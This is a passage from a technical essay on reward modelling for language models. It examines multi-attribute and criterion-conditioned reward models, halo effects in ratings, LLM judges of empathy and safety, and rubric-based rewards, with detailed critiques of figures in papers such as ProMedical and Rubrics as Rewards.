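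An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted online in 2026, checked how often each of the model's 19 outputs on its own gave the preferred response a higher score. It reports that only 1 output passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs built from HelpSteer2's ratings. The audit attributes the HH-RLHF result to responses in that dataset differing in many ways at once.

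The contrast is much weaker than it looks. The audit describes the one successful output as the only one above chance, but the pass mark was 65% accuracy. One output that failed got 61.3% of 800 pairs right, which is far above chance. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. On HelpSteer2, however, the audit passed an output with 57.8% accuracy.

The audit also used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample. If most of those came from the harmlessness half of the dataset, the helpfulness output's 42.9% accuracy is unsurprising, since Bai and colleagues' helpfulness reward models also did worse than chance on harmlessness pairs. The audit also reports results for "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which are not ArmoRM outputs. It must have mislabeled at least some outputs, so its "safety" figures may describe a different one.

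Even a flawless version of this test would give little evidence about whether each output measures the attribute it is labeled with. If annotators didn't care about length, an output that measured verbosity perfectly would predict their overall choices no better than chance. Testing an output against its label requires pairs that differ on the labeled attribute and are close on the rest.

The audit built pairs from HelpSteer2 that differ by at least two points on one attribute and at most one point on the others. The verbosity output was right on 95% of 200 pairs and the complexity output on 86% of 35, but the outputs for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were right on only 65–67%. These five names match real ArmoRM outputs, so this result is more credible than the others. It suggests that the model easily detects long or complicated answers but is worse at distinguishing one kind of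 quality from another. On the helpfulness pairs, several outputs with other names did slightly better than the helpfulness output, though with 200 pairs a gap of four or five percentage points could be chance.

### Halo or real correlation

The scores for different attributes may be similar because good responses tend to be good in several ways, or because a halo effect in the training ratings made the criteria look more alike than they are. A high correlation between two sets of ratings fits both explanations.

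HelpSteer2 illustrates the difficulty. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two versions of the dataset.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Verbosity, unlike correctness, doesn't correlate with helpfulness, so annotators clearly didn't base all five scores on one overall impression. But a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises other scores, would probably show up first in correctness and coherence, because "verbose" isn't praise. Wang, Dong and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation between correctness and helpfulness to the better models that wrote the newer responses. Nearly all of these responses are coherent, so their helpfulness depends on their factual accuracy.

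That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.94 is suspiciously high given how much the annotators disagreed. If their errors on the two attributes were independent, an agreement of 0.79 on each would limit the correlation between three-person averages to about 0.92. The excess is small, but it suggests that annotators who misjudged a response's correctness tended to misjudge its helpfulness in the same direction. Someone who wrongly believes that an answer is false will reasonably call it unhelpful too, so this need not be a halo effect in the usual sense. Either way, the correctness ratings add little, because once helpfulness is known, the remaining variation in correctness is typically only about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

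Psychologists who study exam marking separate halo from real correlation by first accounting for the quality of the work. In simplified form, they split each score into parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality of the essay} + \text{leniency of the rater} + \text{ease of the criterion} + \text{remainder}.$$

If a rater's remainders on different criteria are still correlated, that rater is probably reacting to something beyond the essay's general quality. The measure is imperfect because two skills that really go together, such as spelling and grammar, can also leave correlated remainders.

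In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied this to 12 language models that marked 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, registering the hypotheses before collecting any data. The raw correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The correlations between remainders ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26. So most of the raw correlation seems to reflect the essays themselves, but every judge showed some halo effect.

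Sunkavalli leaves open whether people show less halo than the models. The registered comparison used the models' marks on Portuguese essays and trained humans' marks on English ones, and it suggested that the models had more halo. When Sunkavalli had the models mark the same English essays as the humans, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median model had a halo of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The same humans' halo had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the calculation left the models out. The measure changes too much with the method of calculation to settle who has more halo.

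In the same study, asking a model to score each criterion in a separate call, instead of all five at once, reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. The halo fell for five of the six. This test wasn't part of the registered plan, but it compared the same models on the same essays.

### Can language models rate empathy and safety?

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers use language models as judges instead. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four such judges with three experts with psychiatric training. Each judge and each expert rated ten responses to each of 1,000 mental-health conversations on seven attributes, from 1 to 5. The judges gave all seven ratings in one call, the arrangement that produced more halo with essays.

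"Consistency" in the table is an intraclass correlation. It is 1 if the judge and the experts put the nine response-writing models in the same order with the same gaps between their scores, even if the judge scores every model higher. "Inflation" is the judge's average rating minus the experts'.

| Judge | Empathy: consistency | Empathy: inflation | Safety: consistency | Safety: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
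| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | +0.64 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | +0.82 | 0.48 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | +0.70 | 0.38 | +0.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 | +0.58 | 0.26 | +0.25 |

The judges ranked models well on empathy and badly on safety, even though their safety ratings were closer to the experts' in absolute terms than their empathy ratings were. The experts gave every model an average safety rating between 4.46 and 4.96, and when all the responses are nearly perfect, small differences in opinion change the order. Badawi and colleagues conclude that automated judges can't yet rate safety reliably, but a fairer test would need responses that are actually unsafe.

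The empathy result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a reward model has to score one response at a time. Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over the conversations before calculating consistency, so 0.91 describes how well a judge ranks nine models. The errors they report for empathy suggest that, even after a correction for inflation, a judge's rating would typically differ from the experts' by almost 0.9 points, though some of that is presumably noise in the experts' own ratings. The consistency figures are also imprecise because they are based on only nine models. For Claude's empathy ratings, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

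Across the nine models, the average empathy and safety ratings have a correlation of about 0.8 when experts are the judges and between 0.9 and 0.98 when Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini is the judge. This may be a halo effect, with the LLM judges distinguishing less between the two qualities than the experts did. The evidence is weak because there are only nine data points and many ratings are near the maximum.

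All four judges are now old, and current models may well do better, but it will still matter whether they are used to rank systems or to score single responses.

### How a halo brings conflation back

A regression model learns to predict the ratings it is trained on, including any halo effect in them. More ratings of the same kind make the predictions more precise but don't remove that bias.

Responses A and B from the earlier example have true safety scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and true empathy scores of 0.3 and 0.9. Suppose that raters base their overall impression of a response on its empathy alone, and that each rating they give is the average of the true score and this impression. A's safety rating becomes $(0.9+0.3)/2 = 0.60$, and B's becomes $(0.4+0.9)/2 = 0.65$. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly will score B higher on its separate safety output, even though B is less safe,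 so B would still be chosen if safety were given all the weight.

A halo this strong may be rare, since the order only flips here when the pull is above about 45%. Weaker halos narrow the gap without reversing it, which matters most when the difference in safety is already small. Developers have to address the halo when they collect the ratings. If the raters are language models, using a separate call for each criterion helps. If the raters are human, a developer can assign different people to different criteria, so that those rating safety don't have to think about warmth. The safety raters will still read the warm answer, though, and its style may sway them, as assertiveness swayed the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study.

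## Telling the reward model which criterion to judge

A multi-attribute reward model can score only the criteria that developers chose before training. A criterion-conditioned reward model has one output and takes the criterion as part of its input, so the same model can judge whether an answer about blood thinners warns of bleeding and whether an answer about grief is kind.

ProMedical, the project in which Geng and colleagues use the term "scalar conflation", trains a reward model of this kind and includes experiments meant to show that conflation does harm.

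### One training example per criterion

ProMedical's training data consists of about 52,000 medical questions with answers from three language models. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a rubric for each question. The rubric's proficiency items cover accuracy and completeness, and their weights add to 1. Excellence items give answers a bonus for qualities such as empathy and clear logic. Safety items describe serious errors, such as dangerous advice.

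Medical professionals checked the rubrics in batches of 500, and their corrections became examples for the next batch. One early rubric failed any answer that disclosed it came from an AI, because the user had written "If you are a doctor". The experts rewrote the rubric so that this disclosure counted as safe.

A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this.

| Item | Type | Response A (curt) | Response B (warm) |
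|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether ibuprofen is safe to take | Proficiency, weight 0.4 | Yes | No |
| Explains the bleeding risk | Proficiency, weight 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Suggests another way to ease the pain | Proficiency, weight 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the user's discomfort | Excellence | No | Yes |
| Is well organised | Excellence | No | Yes |
| Omits a warning about a dangerous interaction | Safety | No | Yes |

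ProMedical turns this pair into six training examples, each with one item and its own label. A wins on three items (including safety, where "yes" counts against a response), and B wins on the other three. Including the item in the input keeps these labels from conflicting, whereas they would cancel out if a developer pooled them without the items.

The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the criterion $c$ added:

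$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,c,y_w)-r(x,c,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the better response on criterion $c$, so the same response can be $y_w$ in one example and $y_l$ in the next.

GPT-4.1 made the labels, and it agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. Labels from doctors would have been far more expensive, because a doctor needed about half an hour per pair in the test set. At that rate, labelling one pair per training question would take 26,000 hours. But the 93.2% is an average over all kinds of items, and Geng and colleagues found that the largest single source of GPT-4.1's errors was loose criteria for judging information about medical risk. The labels may therefore be less reliable on safety than on other items.

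A rubric needs a yes or no for each response, but Bradley–Terry scores are only meaningful relative to each other, so a score of 1.5 could mean a pass on one item and a fail on another. Geng and colleagues use calibrated thresholds to convert the scores into yes-or-no answers, which match the doctors' verdicts about 90% of the time on their test set. However, the loss doesn't ensure that the same thresholds will work for new items.

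### Safety first, then everything else

The verdicts on a response add up to three totals. $S_1$ is the weighted sum of the proficiency items it meets, $S_2$ is the number of excellence items it meets, and $S_3$ is the number of safety violations. To rank two responses, ProMedical compares violations first:

$$A \succ B \iff \begin{cases} S_3(A) < S_3(B), & \text{or} \\ S_1(A) > S_1(B) & \text{if } S_3 \text{ is equal, or} \\ S_2(A) > S_2(B) & \text{if } S_3 \text{ and } S_1 \text{ are both equal.} \end{cases}$$

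In one of the paper's cases, a worried husband asks about his wife's prenatal test after an earlier loss. The more empathetic of two answers reassures him by citing "15+ years" of experience with such reports, which a language model doesn't have. This claim violates a safety item about false credentials, so the plainer answer wins.

GRPO needs a number for each response instead of a ranking, so Geng and colleagues use

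$$R = \mathrm{clip}\big(S_1+\alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta .$$

The value of each bonus is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how far bonuses can lift a response above perfect proficiency. The clipped part can't exceed $1+\beta$, so if the penalty $\lambda$ is larger than that, any response with a violation scores below every response without one. (If $\lambda$ is exactly $1+\beta$, which the formula allows, a superb answer with one violation can tie with a safe but useless one.)

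With $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$, response A gets 0.7 and response B gets $0.3+0.5-2=-1.2$. Without the penalty, B would get 0.8 and win, even though A is more proficient. So the reward puts safety first, as the ranking rule does, but doesn't always put proficiency ahead of excellence.

Geng and colleagues call the penalty a hard constraint, but in GRPO it only affects training when the sampled responses differ in their number of violations. If all eight responses sampled for a question contain one violation each, subtracting the group's mean removes the penalty, and training favours whichever unsafe answer is the most proficient and empathetic.

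### What ProMedical's tests found

The main test set has 795 questions, with labels from licensed physicians. Splitting the pairs by criterion and dropping ties gives 5,505 comparisons, of which 3,625 concern proficiency, 1,650 excellence and only 230 safety. Geng and colleagues also tested their approach on UltraMedical, an existing set of medical preferences.

| What changes | What the test measures | Before | After |
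|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model receives the criterion | Pairwise accuracy | 83.15% | 88.50% |
| Reward model receives the criterion | Accuracy on safety | 81.33% | 90.26% |
| Policy trains on the "explicit" reward instead of a blended score | Safety of its answers | 81.50% | 90.26% |
| Reward model trains on one example per criterion | Accuracy on UltraMedical | 81.94% | 83.60% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the first three results support the scalar conflation hypothesis. But none of these tests varies fluency while keeping safety fixed, so they can't show that the model confused safety with fluency.

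### Figures that don't fit together

Some of the numbers also appear to be wrong. In the ablation table, where the researchers remove one part of the method at a time, the full reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 88.50% and a safety accuracy of 90.26%. In the main results table, 88.50% is its accuracy on safety when it judges responses one at a time, and 90.26% is its pairwise accuracy on proficiency. The 88.50% also can't be an average of the ablation table's figures for proficiency, excellence and safety, since all three are above 90%.

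The paper also gives those three figures (90.85%, 92.80% and 90.26%) for the trained policy. A reward model's accuracy is how often it agrees with doctors, while a policy's score is how good its answers are. The two are very unlikely to match by chance to two decimal places on all three measures, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Some rows of the reward model ablation look like results for a policy. In one, Geng and colleagues replace the safety veto with a milder penalty, and safety falls from 90.26% to 82.65%. But the veto applies only after the reward model has scored each criterion and isn't part of its loss, so removing it shouldn't affect how well the model judges safety. They attribute the fall to the policy writing very long answers to make up for safety penalties, which makes sense only if they measured a policy.

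The comparison with larger models has a similar problem. The main table lists the reward model's pairwise safety accuracy as 87.39%, ten points above GPT-5's, but an appendix lists it as 77.39%, the same as GPT-5's. The lower figure appears to be correct, because it matches the appendix's overall accuracy of 90.26% across all 5,505 comparisons. Averaging the proficiency, excellence and safety accuracies, weighted by number of comparisons, gives 90.26% with the lower figure and 90.68% with the higher one. The same calculation reproduces the appendix's totals for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

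Other figures fit 87.39% better than 77.39%. For example, the reward model ranks whole responses with 86.55% accuracy, and Geng and colleagues say that this can't exceed its safety accuracy. The two candidates differ by only 23 of the 230 safety comparisons, but the difference changes the conclusion. At 77.39%, the reward model would only match GPT-5 on safety and do slightly worse than DeepSeek-R1, which got 80%.

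### How much of the loss is built into the test

Even if the ablation figures are right, a reward model that doesn't receive the criterion is at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with what it has learned. It gives each response one score, so it has to pick the same winner for every criterion. If $k$ of a pair's $n$ criteria favour one response and the rest favour the other, the share it gets right is at most

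$$\frac{\max(k,\,n-k)}{n}.$$

ProMedical's test set has about seven comparisons per question. If six of the seven favour one response, a reward model that isn't told the criterion can get at most 86% of them right. The reward model that wasn't told the criterion scored between 81% and 86% on proficiency, excellence and safety. That may be close to the best any single score could do, depending on how often the criteria disagree, which Geng and colleagues don't report.

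The ablation therefore doesn't show that training without criteria makes a model worse at judging responses. One could test that by comparing the two reward models on pairs where every criterion favours the same response, since a model can judge those pairs correctly without being told the criterion.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which every criterion that favours one response is matched by a second criterion that favours the other. A model that ignores the criterion therefore can't do better than chance. The dataset can test whether a model uses the criterion, but it doesn't measure how often real criteria conflict.

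At the other extreme, giving the reward model the criterion made little difference on PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs from *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In each pair, three human annotators agreed that one response met a stated principle, such as clarity or the absence of repetition, and the other didn't. A Bradley–Terry reward model that wasn't given the principle still picked the right response 89.5% of the time. A model that was given it scored 91.6%, a lead of only about ten pairs, which could be chance. In the accuracy category, the model given the principle did slightly worse, with 89.4% against 91.5%. Most of the principles describe ordinary faults, and a response with one of these faults is usually worse overall. The benchmark has no category for safety or empathy.

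The harm from leaving out the criterion depends heavily on how often the criteria conflict. They probably conflict more often in ProMedical than in PrincipleBench, because each ProMedical rubric mixes medical accuracy with empathy and style.

### The smaller gain on UltraMedical

The UltraMedical test is probably fairer, because it seems to use one overall preference per pair. Geng and colleagues compared three ways of training on it. A reward model given only the question and the responses scored 81.94%. Adding the whole rubric to the input raised this to 82.32%, and training on one example per criterion raised it to 83.60%. Most of the gain therefore came from splitting up the labels rather than from adding text to the input.

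They repeated the comparison with rubrics from two other methods and with a version of their own that consults medical literature, each on two base models. Training on one example per criterion beat training without criteria in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. This consistency is better evidence than the larger figure from ProMedical's own test set. However, the paper describes the three columns of results both as ways of training and as levels of evaluation, so the test labels may also have differed between columns. If they did, the comparison would again favour the models that received criteria.

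### The policy experiment may only test the penalty

The policy trained on a blended score was slightly more proficient than the one trained on the "explicit" reward (91.20% against 90.85%) but much less safe. Geng and colleagues write that the blended-score policy made up for safety violations with length and fluency.

But the explicit reward is also a single number, computed with the formula that includes the penalty $\lambda$. The blended score is a weighted sum of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$. Both rewards merge separate criterion scores before training, and they differ mainly in how much a violation lowers the reward. The paper's method section even introduces the penalty formula as part of "implicit" alignment, the label the paper later uses for the blended score.

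The odd row in the reward model ablation supports the same conclusion. When a milder penalty replaced the veto and the criteria were kept, safety was 82.65%, barely above the blended score's 81.50%. If that is a policy result, as the explanation suggests, the size of the penalty accounts for about 7.6 of the 8.8 points.

The experiment also doesn't compare a policy whose reward model judged each criterion with one whose reward model learned from holistic labels. Geng and colleagues report that their policy beat one trained on UltraMedical's ordinary preferences, including on HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. But the two policies again differed in both their training data and the form of their reward.

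### Better evidence that style gets mixed in

Work on other reward models gives clearer support for the idea that overall preferences mix style with substance. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and varies their style. In its easy setting, the correct answer is more detailed and better formatted than the incorrect one, and in its hard setting this is reversed.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on the same prompts and responses with different kinds of labels. For the model that reads principles, they started from comments that people had written about each response. A language model extracted principles from the comments, such as "code readability: no", and had to cite the words that supported each one. They kept a principle only if all the annotators of a response had mentioned something similar, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to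 about 100,000. The reward model then learned to answer yes or no for a given response and principle, and the reward is

$$r(x,c,y) = \log P(\text{yes}\mid x,c,y) - \log P(\text{no}\mid x,c,y).$$

Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a natural zero point, where yes and no are equally likely, so it avoids the problem with thresholds in ProMedical.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
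|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no criterion | 89.2% | 64.2% |
| Yes or no, always on "helpfulness" | 85.3% | 72.2% |
| Yes or no, on a stated principle | 85.5% | 80.5% |

The Bradley–Terry model lost 25 points when style favoured the wrong answer, while the model with stated principles lost 5. The model with stated principles did worse in the easy setting, as one would expect if style was helping the Bradley–Terry model there. Stated principles account for only part of the improvement, because the middle row shows that replacing comparisons with yes-or-no labels on helpfulness, which is itself an overall judgement, removed almost half of the drop.

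*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares language models before and after they are trained as Bradley–Terry reward models. After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 79.5% to 84.6% in the easy setting but fell from 62.8% to 56.2% in the hard one. A larger model changed in the same way. Training on overall preferences apparently made both models rely more on style. Geng and colleagues make a similar claim, but about safety instead of correctness. Part of the decline may have occurred because the original model could write out its reasoning before judging, while a Bradley–Terry model outputs a score directly.

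There is also some evidence that telling the reward model which criterion to judge improves the policy trained with it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, scoring the answers to each prompt on just one principle taken from the human comments. This raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general chat ability, from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 using a Bradley–Terry reward model. However, only the reward model with principles reasoned at length before each verdict, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a principle.

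### Somebody still has to choose the criterion

The researchers chose a suitable criterion for each part of RM-Bench. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the model's overall score fell only from 83.6% to 81.9%. On JudgeBench, which also mostly tests correctness, it fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, about the same as a model trained only on helpfulness. A well-chosen criterion can therefore account for much of a model's advantage.

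Pitis and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses under the right criterion $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the reward model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the criterion that the system actually uses. Then

$$\big|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| \;\le\; \big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big| + \big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big| .$$

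The first term on the right-hand side is the error in judging the responses on the correct criterion. The second is the error from using the wrong criterion, and it disappears if a developer supplies the correct one.

A more specific criterion is easier to apply but harder to choose. In the extreme case, the criterion is "the preferred response is A", which makes judging trivial and leaves all the difficulty in choosing the criterion. ProMedical's rubrics are quite specific, so Gemini, which writes them, decides much of what an ordinary reward model would have to work out by itself.

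### Criteria that weren't in training

Putting the criterion into words is attractive mainly because a developer could write a new one without collecting new labels. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 handwritten principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The model ranked pairs of responses correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, but as in ProMedical, some of that gap is unavoidable when different principles favour different responses.

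The training method mattered as much as the data. When the researchers trained the model to imitate correct evaluations instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy on the new principles fell to 62.3%, well below the starting model's. They suggest that imitation led the model to memorise.

These results show that a model can apply new principles similar to those it was trained on. The same team wrote all 200 principles, and the labels for both training and testing came from a consensus of four language models, including GPT-4.1. Two people checked each test ranking and kept it only if both found it valid. Doing well on the test therefore partly means agreeing with other language models about what a principle requires.

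On PrincipleBench, which uses human labels, RewardAnything scored 73.5%, well below the Bradley–Terry model, which wasn't given the principle. The comparison puts RewardAnything at a disadvantage because it had to pick the right response in both orders of presentation. Guessing would therefore give it 25%, compared with 50% for models that score each response separately. Still, the result suggests that giving a model a principle doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it well.

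ProMedical's rubrics differ for every question, so most test items are new in wording, but the reward model has seen many items of each type. In what amounts to a harder test, Geng and colleagues removed the safety examples from training. Accuracy on safety fell from 90.26% to 79.20%, slightly below the 81.33% of the version that never received any criteria. If those figures can be trusted, naming a safety criterion did not help a model that had not been trained to judge safety. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found something similar when they named a criterion that had never been applied to that kind of prompt in training.

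Code may be a good place to study this, because some criteria are measurable. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) collected more than 350,000 preferences between pieces of code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Their benchmark includes pairs whose speed was measured by running the code, so a halo effect can't influence those labels. Their reward models can score code on any combination of the five criteria. Paul and colleagues report that describing each criterion in the input lets one model learn all five with little interference between them, and that existing reward models are poor at judging anything except correctness.

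### Overall labels can distort separate verdicts

Some reward models write their own criteria, judge the responses on each one and then pick a winner. If training rewards only the right winner, a model can choose the winner first and then write verdicts that support it. The verdicts may therefore not explain the choice, even though they make the model look more transparent than one that gives a single score.

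Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* by comparing a model's verdicts (A, B or a tie) with written human feedback, which another language model had organised by criterion. "Verdict accuracy" in the table covers only criteria that matched one in the human feedback.

| Training | Correct winner | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example evaluations only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
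| Then reinforcement learning on the winner alone | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Then reinforcement learning with supervision of criteria and verdicts | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Reinforcement learning on the winner alone made the model better at choosing the winner and worse at explaining the choice. This form of scalar conflation would be hard to notice, since the model still lists separate verdicts. Jian and colleagues' model may have the same weakness, because its reinforcement learning also rewards scores that agree with overall preferences.

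To prevent it, Chen and colleagues split example evaluations into one training example per criterion, much as ProMedical does, and used them to train a separate judge. This judge sees the prompt, both responses and one criterion, but not the other criteria or the final choice. During reinforcement learning, the main model earns a reward for the share of its verdicts that match the judge's:

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\ell_i = \ell_i^{\text{judge}}\big],$$

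where $m$ is the number of criteria and $\ell_i$ is the model's verdict on criterion $i$. A model that says A is better on everything because A is the winner loses reward wherever the judge disagrees. The main model also learns from reference rubrics which criteria to consider. Removing the reward for matching the judge lowered verdict accuracy from 65.75% to 56.45%, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

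The judge has to assess criteria that the main model has just generated, and training it for this task mattered more than its size. The main model averaged 79.7% at choosing winners on RewardBench and RM-Bench with a trained judge of 4 billion parameters, and 78.9% with an untrained one of 32 billion. Even with the best training, about a third of the main model's verdicts on individual criteria were wrong.

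## Rubrics checked item by item

ProMedical trains a reward model to judge answers one rubric item at a time. Other developers give the rubric to a general-purpose language model and use that as the judge, without training a reward model. They don't need preference labels, and they can change what the policy learns by editing the rubric.

### How the items are written and checked

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The model received the question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. It had to write 7 to 20 items that a judge could check without outside knowledge and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The average rubric had 7.5 items, so most were close to the minimum.

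One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting acidosis too quickly can be harmful. The table paraphrases the rubric and gives the weight of each label.

| Item | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
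| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows that the formula gives 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't leave out the risk of giving the full dose | Pitfall | 0.9 |

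During training, the policy generates 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini checks whether each answer meets each item. An answer's reward is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items, here 5.3. GRPO then compares the 16 rewards.

Suppose a cautious answer recommends 150 mEq, explains the partial correction and warns about the full dose, but shows no calculation. It scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Another answer uses the patient's values and the formula, then recommends all 780 mEq. It scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. But two of the items it fails require some caution along with something the answer does contain, the calculation in one and the severity in the other. If the judge passes both items because the answer meets half of each, its reward rises to 0.51, higher than the cautious answer's.

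The instructions for writing medical rubrics describe an answer as invalid if it misses an essential item. The sum doesn't enforce this, since an answer that misses the safe dose loses only 1.0 of the 5.3 points.

### Many verdicts or one mark

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10. They tested both versions on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The policy trained on summed verdicts scored 29.8%, and the one trained on the overall mark scored 31.9%. A policy trained on an overall mark given without a rubric scored 24.9%, according to Scale AI's own *Rubrics as Rewards* page.

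This counts against the simplest form of the conflation claim, that merging criteria into one judgement is itself harmful. HealthBench also adds up verdicts on separate items, which should favour a policy trained the same way, yet the policy trained on an overall mark scored two points higher.

This comparison doesn't count against stating criteria, because the judge that gave an overall mark also had the full list. Both versions give GRPO one number per answer, but they weigh the items differently. A judge that reads everything can give a very low mark to an answer that recommends 780 mEq, while a fixed sum can deduct only the weights of the items the answer fails. Scale AI concludes that it is better to trust a capable judge than a formula. Gunjal and colleagues are more cautious. They note that fixed weights are hard to tune but easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to developers.

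The judge may also have affected the result. Later work found that GPT-4o-mini makes many mistakes on individual items, and summing the item scores passes each one on to the policy. A better judge might close or reverse a two-point gap.

Another experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 of HealthBench's other prompts, always using a single overall score as the reward.

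| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The eight-point gain over a judge given neither a rubric nor a reference answer is much more convincing. Naming the criteria helped a great deal here, even though the judge never gave a separate verdict on each one.

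### Rubrics drawn from pairs of responses

Developers already have large collections of holistic labels, and two recent methods turn these into rubrics.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) have a large model analyse the chosen and rejected responses separately, quoting the passages that support each point. The model then writes a short rubric that explains why the chosen response won. The researchers discard any rubric that leads a judge to the wrong winner, and train a smaller model on 3,000 of the remaining examples to write rubrics for new pairs.

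With these rubrics, an untuned Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three reward-model benchmarks. It averaged 76.4% without a rubric and 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on examples written in one step, without the separate analysis. The best single-score reward model in the paper averaged 81.4%, but the single-score models had different training data.

The baseline of 76.4% may be too low. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B without a rubric scored 89.1% on RewardBench, while Liu and colleagues measured 79.7%. Against the higher figure, the CDRRM rubrics add 1.3 points on RewardBench instead of 10.7. They still add six points on RM-Bench, which controls for style.

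C2 uses a labelled pair to find out which rubrics help. A model writes 16 rubrics for the pair, and the researchers measure how each one changes the judge's confidence in the labelled winner $l$ over the other response $\bar l$:

$$m(\text{rubric}) = \log P(l \mid \text{rubric}) - \log P(\bar l \mid \text{rubric}).$$

The method keeps the rubric that pushes the judge furthest towards the label and the one that pushes it furthest away. The rubric writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise and ignore misleading ones.

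C2 has the fairest baseline of these methods, a judge trained on the same 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs to reason and then pick a winner. Across four benchmarks, C2 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 55.0% to 58.3% with an older model. But the baseline is not a Bradley–Terry model, so the comparison is weak evidence about scalar rewards. Policies trained with C2's choices also scored 2.7 and 6.0 points higher on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, after a correction for length.

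Kawabata and Sugawara also show that a bad rubric can be worse than none. On 300 hard pairs, Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with rubrics it had rated poorly. The ratings are partly circular, because they took into account how well each rubric separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric that favoured the wrong response would get a low rating for that reason alone.

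A rubric can lead to the labelled winner without containing the annotator's reason for choosing it, as can the principles that Inverse Constitutional AI derives. CDRRM's rubrics can also be so specific that they nearly amount to a verdict. In one example, the longer of two summaries breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric requires a summary that isn't "cut off mid-sentence".

### Rubrics that need no stored labels

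In the Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues, a judge lists the differences between two responses and writes weighted items about them, following a general guideline. The judge then compares the responses on each item, giving a verdict from −2 to 2, and a separate program computes the weighted average of the verdicts.

The researchers use about 2,000 labelled preference pairs only to improve the guideline, not to write these items. They add, delete or change principles and check whether the judge then agrees with more of the labels. Jia and colleagues worry that rubrics drawn directly from labels also reflect the quirks of particular annotators.

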